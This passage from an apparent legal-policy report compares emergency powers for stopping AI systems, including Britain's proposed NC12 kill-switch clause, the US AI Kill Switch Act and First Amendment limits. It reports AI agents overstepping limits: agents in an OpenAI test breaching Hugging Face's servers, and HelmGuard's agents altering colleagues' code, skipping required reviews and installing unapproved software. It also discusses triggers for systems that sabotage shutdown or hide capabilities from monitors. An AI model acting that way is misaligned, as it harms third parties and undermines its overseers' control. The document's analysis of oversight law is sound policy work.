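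The tariff case also shows how long an unlawful order can last. Trump imposed the first of these tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against him within months but let him keep collecting them while he appealed, and importers paid for about a year. A company facing a legally doubtful ban on AI development might likewise have to obey it for a long time before the courts reached a final decision. Anthropic obeyed the order on Fable 5 the same evening.

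#### The ban on Chinese and Russian car technology

The Commerce Department has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose at least one class-wide ban. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit deals in information technology from suppliers under the jurisdiction or control of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. In June 2024 it used this power against one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The class-wide ban came in January 2025, when it published a rule on connected cars that applies without naming any company.

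Starting with the 2027 model year, the rule bars the import or sale of passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software that connects them to outside networks or drives them automatically. A similar ban on hardware starts with the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new cars with this technology in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

This is good evidence that a class-wide technology ban can work as a domestic legal instrument, but poor evidence that one can be imposed quickly. The department first asked for public comments on 1 March 2024, published the final rule ten and a half months later, and gave manufacturers years of notice.

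Commerce could try to write a similar rule for AI models from the same countries, since its regulations already cover technology integral to AI. Such a rule wouldn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban on downloading foreign weights would also face IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because the department's power comes from that law.

### The Defense Production Act and other American powers

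The Defense Production Act requires no foreign threat. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so the government could get the supplies it needed. It lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders, allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and demand information from companies. Congress has since widened "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure.

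In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before anyone had challenged it in court, so no judge ruled on whether the Act authorized it.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the Defense Production Act could not be used to stop AI training. She reviews uses of the Act from the mining programmes of the 1950s to the ventilators of 2020 and concludes that its purpose is to secure supplies of tangible goods. If a duty to report test results exceeds that purpose, an order to stop training certainly does. But Mehra also thinks that Trump exceeded the Act when he kept meat-packing plants open in 2020, and that Biden did so when he sped up baby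 formula production. Such use by presidents of both parties suggests that the Act's limits are looser in practice than she argues.

Bullock and colleagues find the argument about production unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. Their reasoning supports a reporting duty well but gives only weak support to a ban. They suggest that the government could restrict development by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or by ordering other companies to put different work first. For large training runs, that could come close to a class-wide ban. They say this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used the Act to increase production.

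Mark and Scher (2025) reject the idea in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how Congress could restrict dangerous AI. They argue that the Act lets the government secure resources for itself but gives it no general power to keep them from others. They accept that advanced chips might count as scarce materials, but argue that model weights can't, because anyone who has them can make another copy. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024), a short post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, likewise finds no clear provision for stopping AI systems made at home.

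The critics have the better argument on release and deployment. On training, the word "allocate" gives the government an argument, but the major questions doctrine would probably defeat it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not include a power to move the country away from coal. Using a supply law to decide who may train AI models would be a similar stretch, and it would affect an industry that attracted over $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

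The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025. In 1990 Congress let the Act lapse a few months before the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush had to recreate some of its provisions by executive order.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a war or national emergency, shut down devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigation aids over more than five miles. Bullock and colleagues point out that many computers could technically fit this description, though perhaps not servers that communicate through optical fibre. No president has used the provision against computers, and a court would probably hesitate to read a rule about radio equipment as granting power over the AI industry.

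Two less dramatic powers could allow partial restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has made several companies delete models built with improperly collected data, but it proceeds against one company at a time. The government could also forbid its contractors to release powerful models without a safety review. This condition would cover all contractors at once, but a developer could avoid it by giving up federal money.

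Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must pass a new law, and they warn that even then ordinary rulemaking would be too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say that approval takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268, including the last 60-day review.

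An agency that skips public comment for "good cause" risks having a court set its rule aside. One court allowed this for a 2003 rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, although the attacks that prompted the rule had happened more than a year earlier. Another court set aside the pandemic mask requirement for public transport, partly because the health agency hadn't justified skipping comments. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures in advance.

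### Britain's emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general emergency power. It lets the King make emergency regulations on the advice of ministers. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

An emergency means an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to things such as energy, money, communications and health services. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary and urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the problem.

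Once these tests are met, ministers can do almost anything that an act of Parliament could do, including prohibiting specified activities. They could immediately ban every training run above 10^26 operations, or forbid anyone to publish the weights of a particular kind of model. Their regulations can't ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act, or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. For a company with billions of pounds at stake, the court order that might follow a breach would probably matter more than the criminal penalty.

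Parliament gets a vote much sooner than under the ordinary made affirmative procedure. Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them. If Parliament is on a long break, it must return within about five days, so ministers can't use a summer recess to postpone the vote. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new regulations, which must meet the same tests and win another vote.

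An AI-run attack on hospitals or the electricity supply would almost certainly qualify as an emergency. The Hugging Face breach would not, because its known effects fell far short of serious damage to human welfare. A model that looks dangerous but hasn't yet hurt anyone is a harder case. A forecast that a training run might produce such a model next year would probably fail, since the emergency must be "about to occur" and Parliament would have time to pass a law. Ministers relied on public health law rather than this power for the coronavirus lockdowns of 2020, so the pandemic produced no ruling on how close a danger has to be.

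Courts can also set aside emergency regulations that interfere too much with rights such as freedom of expression, because the Act treats the regulations as delegated legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act. A ban in an act of Parliament would be much safer, because courts can't set it aside.

#### The directions against Huawei

Britain used a narrower power to restrict Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In July 2020 ministers announced that operators would have to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027. In November 2021 Parliament passed the legislation to enforce this, and in October 2022, 27 months after the announcement, the government issued the legal directions to 35 operators.

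The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a supplier and tell operators how far they may use its products, if the minister considers this necessary for national security and proportionate. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover. The Huawei measures were individual directions to named operators about one named supplier, but together they worked almost like an industry-wide ban.

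A minister could use the same power to keep a particular company's AI models out of British telecoms networks. The power doesn't cover hospitals, banks or the laboratories that train the models. The Huawei case suggests that an announcement can change behaviour before any law is in place, because operators started planning around the ban long before the government issued formal directions. Those operators were a few large companies that need the government's goodwill, and an announcement would probably work less well on an anonymous developer who wants to publish a model's weights.

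### What the European Union can restrict

Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that providers of general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots, comply with their duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the Union. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments.

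If a provider fails to comply with such a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. These powers have applied since August 2026.

Each request is an individual direction, so the Commission can't use article 93 to ban a whole class of models. It probably can't stop a training run under the article either, because the strongest remedies concern models on the market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before that stage.

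Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain classes of AI practices for everyone, including some forms of manipulation and social scoring. The Commission can only propose additions to the list, which the European Parliament and the Council of member governments must then pass as legislation. They did so in 2026, when they added AI-generated intimate imagery.

The European Commission can use delegated acts to change the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and the training-compute threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The EU's legislators thus let the Commission decide who has extra duties, but kept the power to ban for themselves. A new ban on research would also have to respect article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research but allows legislators to set proportionate limits.

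### Does the First Amendment protect algorithms and weights?

Even if Congress passed a clear statute, a ban would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the answer depends on which part of an AI system the government restricts. People write training algorithms in a readable programming language, teach them to students and discuss them with colleagues, so courts would likely protect them as speech. Weights instruct a machine, and engineers don't use them to explain ideas to one another, so Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely doesn't protect them.

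On this view, the government would have the most freedom to stop the release of dangerous weights and the least to stop the publication of a research paper. Training falls in between. The algorithm may be speech, but running it for months on thousands of chips looks more like conduct, which the government can regulate even when the instructions for it are speech.

The best test of this argument is a group of cryptography cases from the 1990s. American rules then treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and publishing it online could require an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as both a paper and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint,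 a ban on publication before it happens. A law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website brought another case, *Junger v. Daley*. In 2000 a different appeals court held in that case that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges must consider what the code can do.

These rulings support the first half of Mark and Scher's argument fairly well, but they carry less authority than people often assume. The Bernstein ruling binds no court, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. A company that keeps its training algorithm secret also has a weaker claim to be communicating than Bernstein, an academic who wanted to share his work.

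The cases give less support to the claim that the First Amendment doesn't protect model weights. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and read the Bernstein ruling as denying protection to object code. But the judges expressly gave no opinion on object code, since Snuffle, the encryption program in the case, didn't involve any. A developer who publishes weights could argue that releasing them communicates a scientific result, because other researchers study and modify them. The government would answer that weights are purely functional. Bullock and colleagues think this makes weights easier to restrict than source code, but no court has ruled on the question.

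The AEI post cites the legal scholar John Villasenor, who sees a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects using lawfully gathered data to train a large model.

Later rulings have mostly favoured the government. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2008 a judge allowed a prosecution for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher also cite decisions on computer files for making guns. In these cases the judges cared more about what the code did than about whether it was speech. The Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok decision also helps the government. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing a sale but upheld it anyway, partly because they accepted Congress's judgement about future risks to national security. An order from a single official, without hearings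 or a vote, might receive less deference.

#### Why a ban is harder to defend than a licence

The wording of a ban affects how strictly a court will examine it. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, the government must usually show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the rule applies regardless of content, the government only has to show a substantial connection to an important interest. A ban on training runs above a certain size should face the easier test because it applies whatever subjects the model covers, while a ban on models that explain how to make biological weapons may face the harder one.

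The government might still pass the harder test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred Americans from teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could treat AI help with biological weapons similarly, but might find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

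Mark and Scher also think that licensing has a better chance in court than a moratorium. Judges have accepted speech licensing schemes that have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and that make the government justify each refusal. An outright ban has none of these safeguards, and Mark and Scher warn that it could come close to the kind of prior restraint that courts presume to be unconstitutional. Ministers like a class-wide ban because it needs no applications or individual decisions, but those procedures would help a restriction survive in an American court.

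A ban on offering a model to the public also affects users. Mark and Scher argue that text a person produces with a language model is likely protected as that person's own speech, and that the public has a right to receive information. Users could therefore sue even if the developer did not. In 2020, American users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, persuaded a judge to block Trump's restrictions on the app on free-speech grounds.

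### Could a government make AI research secret?

ControlAI's draft would ban some research outright. A government could instead allow the research but forbid its publication. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such secrecy in the United States would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The phrase comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Only two justices signed the opinion containing it, but later courts have used it as a test.

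The Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can create a very broad secrecy rule, in effect a class-wide ban on communicating a branch of knowledge. Since 1946 the Act has restricted information about manufacturing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel, and in 1954 Congress added weapon design. The Act covers information based on its subject, so a physicist's new idea about bomb design is secret from the moment she has it, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule also applies to private and academic research.

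Only one court has directly considered whether this is constitutional. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article that set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop it, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive*. He reasoned that the article might help cause a nuclear war, which would leave nobody with any rights to protect.

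In *United States v. Progressive*, a judge stopped the publication of technical information about a catastrophic weapon. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The case shows that a judge may block this kind of publication, but it doesn't establish that the Supreme Court would agree.

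The government would find it harder to justify keeping AI research secret. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The breaches of 2026 would give the government better evidence, but stolen datasets do far less harm than a nuclear explosion. A paper on a cheaper training method is also several steps from any harm, because somebody would still have to get the chips, train a model and misuse it. A court might accept secrecy for something much narrower, such as a tested method for getting a model to design a dangerous virus.

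Nuclear secrets are also harder to use than many AI secrets. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments control closely, while many AI ideas can be tested on ordinary computers, at least on a small scale. Mark and Scher accept that it would be extremely difficult to monitor whether researchers were keeping AI secrets. Prosecuting those who didn't could reveal more of the secret in a public trial, which is partly why prosecutions for leaking nuclear information are rare.

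Scientists can also agree among themselves to keep a finding secret, which raises no First Amendment problem because the amendment restricts only the government. In 1940, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, American researchers withheld a finding that graphite was excellent at slowing neutrons, which allows a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists mismeasured graphite's properties and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it.

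AI companies that made a similar agreement might worry about competition law. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and it gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Bullock and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this to agree on a pause or a limit on the size of training runs. Such an agreement could cover most frontier development if every large American developer signed it, but it wouldn't bind a company that refused.

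## What emergency powers over AI have been proposed, and what would they cover?

By late November 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had enacted an emergency power specific to AI, though politicians and campaigners in both countries had drafted several. Most of these drafts provide for individual directions. In Britain, only ControlAI's would let a minister extend a class-wide ban by order.

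Two cases help show what each draft would cover. The first is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The second is hypothetical. A developer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and trains a powerful model on them for three and a half months, without offering it to customers or telling any official. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $100 million. In both cases the danger arises before the public can use the model.

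### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, wrote and tabled new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the British proposal that comes closest to a kill switch. The text, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), has 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI backed the clause and the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

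NC12 would not give ministers the power directly. It would let them make regulations, and those regulations would create the power, so ministers would have nothing to use on the day the bill became law. With the regulations in place, the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed". The minister would first need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

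- one or more of the networks or information systems the bill protects had suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

A reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services counts as a catastrophic risk, even if nobody dies. The definition also covers severe, large-scale harm to human life and a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence.

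Suppose criminals use a public chatbot, running in a London data centre, to break into the computers of several hospitals, which start turning patients away. The minister could order the data centre to switch off the chatbot or to shut down entirely, even if it also held records for banks and other hospitals. NC12 doesn't require the minister to choose the less damaging order, although a court would probably expect a good reason for not doing so.

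Within seven days the minister would have to send Parliament a report with the direction and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would get a binding vote, and the direction would have no expiry date. Before a data centre reopened, its operator would have to report on the incident and put measures in place to prevent another. This gives the operator a route to reopening, though the fault may lie with an AI company that rents the machines.

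Computer Weekly reported that the government would have to give data centres as much notice as possible and that data centres could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The clause gives them less protection than that. Ministers would have to give written notice, with reasons, as soon as reasonably practicable after they had acted. The right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or award compensation, applies to a different power in the same clause. That power lets officials close premises or turn off systems when they suspect an operator of breaking the clause's standing duties.

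Under the standing duties, operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking one of these duties would be an offence, but disobeying the shutdown direction would not be an offence under the clause unless the later regulations made it one. Sobel probably didn't intend this gap, and a short amendment could close it. An operator that received a direction could ask for ordinary judicial review, but would have no special right to compensation.

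The Commons debated NC12, a proposed power to turn off AI systems, on 16 June 2026 along with dozens of other amendments. According to UK Parliament, Sobel argued that having data centres on British soil allows the government to regulate them. Four days earlier, the US government had cut foreign users off from Fable 5, and another Labour MP, Chi Onwurah, cited that order as a reason to worry about dependence on American technology.

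The House voted on three amendments that day, according to UK Parliament. One would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, and it lost by 255 votes to 77. NC12 did not become part of the bill.

### What peers asked for

Peers in the House of Lords revived the idea after the Hugging Face breach, calling for emergency powers such as a kill switch for dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

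Some of the Lords amendments addressed whether the bill covered AI companies at all. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service. According to their explanatory note in the UK Parliament amendment paper, the purpose was to find out whether the definition already included AI agents and large language models. If it did not, a minister's power over "relevant digital service providers" would not have extended to chatbot makers.

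Lord Tarassenko proposed putting the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing, according to Mondaq. MPs had already considered an amendment under which the Institute would receive, within 72 hours, technical details of any reported incident that materially involved machine learning. Both measures would help a minister decide whether to stop an AI system, though neither would itself stop one.

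### What is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill has always contained one power to give orders. Part 4 lets the Secretary of State issue directions for national security, as the minister told MPs in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). These are individual directions to organisations the bill regulates, such as an electricity company, a large data centre or a supplier that a regulator has designated as critical. The Secretary of State must consider each direction proportionate and necessary for national security. A company that disobeys can be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

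Ministers could use Part 4 to order an electricity company to remove an AI agent from its control room. They would find it harder to stop someone from building the agent, because the bill is meant to protect the networks that essential services depend on. To order a data centre to end a customer's training run, they would need to argue that the run threatened those networks. Suspicion that the finished model might be dangerous later probably wouldn't be enough.

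The government also added a regime for "high-risk vendors" in the Lords, one of its 64 amendments. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, said companies might have to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. Ministers could use the regime to keep a supplier out of British infrastructure, as they did with Huawei in telecoms networks, but it would not stop the supplier from training a model or selling it to anyone else.

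#### The government's AI clause

The government's only AI-specific addition came on 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that are victims of an incident.

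A week later the government tabled its clause on gathering information about AI incidents. Miller thinks the clause is too weak because it depends on a "loss of oversight or control", and a company that never watched its agents can't lose oversight of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it is too strong. She says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

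The two accounts are compatible because a government could gather information by inspecting a company and demanding tests. Neither Miller nor Smith describes a power to halt a model or ban a kind of research.

Smith also describes how the bill could give ministers more control over AI developers. If an energy company or a data centre relies on an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill, and ministers may give Part 4 directions to critical suppliers. The government might therefore gain the power to direct OpenAI or Anthropic on national security grounds without ever having proposed a kill switch. The first direction to a developer would be slow, because a regulator must designate the company as a critical supplier beforehand, but later directions could be quick.

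Smith objects that regulation already delays British access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The British figure predates the clause, but it suggests that some companies will launch later in a country whose rules they find uncertain.

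The Lords accepted the clause, but until the bill becomes law neither it nor Part 4 is in force.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, H.R. 9917, contains a clearer power to issue orders than anything in the British bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as a way to slow down or shut down AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is broader than this description in some places and narrower in others.

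#### Which companies and models it covers

The bill has one test for the model and another for the company. A model is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going price for cloud computing. A company meets its test if it operates such a model, or a system that contains one, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts anyone who operates or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

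At $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million hours on an H100 chip. If the chips work at 40% of their top speed, that comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 that many other proposals use. But the price of computing keeps changing. If it fell by half, the same training run would cost $50 million and the law might no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, so officials could correct for this.

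The revenue test also has a time lag. A company that launches its first product in January 2027 and earns $1 billion from it that year would have no duties until 2028. A developer that only publishes model weights might never be covered, because it doesn't host the service and may earn nothing. An order to such a developer would be of little use anyway, since the developer can't switch off other people's copies.

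#### What would trigger an order

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the department could act "when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm". Under the text, harm is only one of four grounds for an order:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system acts in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
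- the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last ground, read literally, covers much ordinary misbehaviour. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found that its AI agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. If those agents ran on a covered model, an official could call any of this the pursuit of an unintended goal. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then legally issue an order to the company that supplied the model.

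The requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident should prevent a national shutdown over a skipped code review. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The drafters probably chose a broad trigger so that officials could act before anyone died, but this leaves the proportionality requirement as the main limit on the power.

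#### From slowing down to switching off

The Secretary could order a company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down completely. The bill introduces this list with "may include", so other proportionate steps seem possible.

The section on the rules the department must write gives a more detailed range of measures, from slowing a model's responses or reducing its computing power, through disabling one capability, to a full shutdown. It also includes moving a service that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department must consider requiring companies to be able to take all these measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. It must also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. Until an incident allowed the Secretary to give an order, the department would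 rely on companies to use the equipment it had made them install.

This gradual approach is one of the bill's best features. With a model like Fable 5, the Secretary could ask for something less than a shutdown, such as disabling the model's ability to write exploit code, if the company had built a way to do that.

#### Challenging and enforcing an order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then verify. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order. The bill sets no deadline for that report, whereas NC12 sets a deadline of seven days.

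The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that uses the full 48 hours may therefore wait a week from the order to learn that it has lost. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

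The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, and for breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might prefer to pay it for a few days. The department must also hold a hearing before it imposes a fine. A court order, which the Attorney General could seek at once, is probably a more effective threat against the largest companies.

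The bill's exception for technical defects could weaken the whole scheme. If a "technical defect" leads to a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as never having happened. The exception is presumably meant to spare companies from fines for small faults. But a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency is also a technical defect, and the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

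Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

### Bans written by the legislature

Like Senator Sanders's bill, S. 2938 would control a class of AI systems without an official having to order it. The bill, which U.S. senators introduced in 2025, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system commercially unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have to give officials detailed information about how they trained the system and how it works. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

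S. 2938 is a conditional ban on a whole class of systems, so it resembles licensing more than an emergency power. It would apply without a triggering event or a minister's decision, and companies would know their duties in advance. It would be less useful against a danger that appeared after a system had passed its evaluation.

### Earlier drafts from Canada and Washington

Canada's government proposed a power to stop individual AI systems four years before the British and American drafts. It introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Section 17 would have let a minister order the person responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using it or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm".

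Section 17 was simple and, unlike NC12, covered private use as well as public release. But the Act left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, and its definition of harm covered only harm to individuals, including damage to their property and economic loss. It might not have covered the harm from a model that broke into a company's servers or weakened national defence.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required permits for powerful models and given a new federal agency emergency powers. The agency could have acted against single projects or imposed a general moratorium on frontier AI, an unusually strong power to ban a whole class of development by order. Congress never took up the bill. Later American proposals kept parts of it, such as shutdown orders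 and checks before release, but none would let an official halt frontier development in general.

### How the proposals compare

The table shows the six choices for five of the powers, along with the result of each test case. It omits the government's October clause, which provides no way to stop anything.

| | NC12 (UK) | Part 4 directions (UK) | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Section 17 (Canada) | ControlAI's draft (UK) |
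|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of order | Individual direction | Individual direction | Individual direction | Individual direction | Class-wide ban |
| Trigger | Compromise of a protected network, involving AI and posing catastrophic risk | National security need | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | Serious risk of imminent harm to individuals | Minister's decision to list a kind of research |
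| What it covers | Data centres, and AI systems available to users or essential services | Organisations the bill regulates | Large companies offering costly models | "High-impact" systems | Research towards systems able to overpower or evade the state |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two others | Minister | Minister, with Parliament's approval |
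| Duration | No expiry date | No expiry date | No expiry date | No expiry date | Until somebody changes the list |
| Review | Report within seven days; ordinary judicial review | Ordinary judicial review | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | Federal Court | Vote in Parliament; ordinary judicial review |
| Enforcement | Duties on data centres, with power to close premises | Fines of up to 10% of turnover | Up to $20 million a day | Court order | Criminal offence; customer registers |
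| Hugging Face breach | No | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful | Not without a new listing |
| Secret training run | Only indirectly | Probably not | No, if the developer has no product | Probably not | Yes, if officials find it |
| Progress | Not added to the bill | In a bill not yet law | In committee | Lapsed in 2025 | Not law |

### The Hugging Face breach

NC12 would not have applied, for several reasons. OpenAI had not released the research model to the British public or to essential services, so it was not "used or deployed". Hugging Face is an American company, and its systems are probably not among those the bill protects. The theft of five datasets also did not pose a catastrophic risk, even on a generous reading. Removing the "used or deployed" requirement alone would therefore not have made the clause apply.

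H.R. 9917 comes closer. OpenAI is clearly large enough, and its agents were pursuing a goal the company had not intended. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

The government could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The agents had left any environment OpenAI controlled once they were on Hugging Face's servers. The exclusion for red-teaming is presumably meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely, so it makes little sense when there is a real victim.

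A lawyer for OpenAI would answer that "other structured testing" has no such definition, and that the agents were taking an organised test throughout. This is probably the better reading. The bill also requires a company to offer "such technology" to others, and OpenAI had not offered this model to anyone. The Secretary could have given an order and hoped to win in court, but an emergency power shouldn't depend on a disputed definition. Legislators could fix the exclusion by ending it as soon as a system enters computers belonging to anyone outside the test.

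Lieu and Moran probably did not mean to exclude the breach. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

If the breach had counted as a covered incident, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, so the department would have had a report by 4 August, about three weeks before the company published its full account.

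The Canadian power to stop people "using" a system would have suited a private test better, but the minister would have needed to show imminent harm to individuals, and the known victim was a company. ControlAI's draft covers research towards superintelligence, which probably doesn't include a hacking test. A minister could have tried to add such tests to the list, but Parliament would have voted too late.

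### The secret training run

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said NC12 would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, Computer Weekly reported. But the shutdown power would not apply in the hypothetical case, because the developer has no users, so its model is not "used or deployed", and it has not compromised anyone's network. A minister who feared the result of the training run could not order the data centre to stop it.

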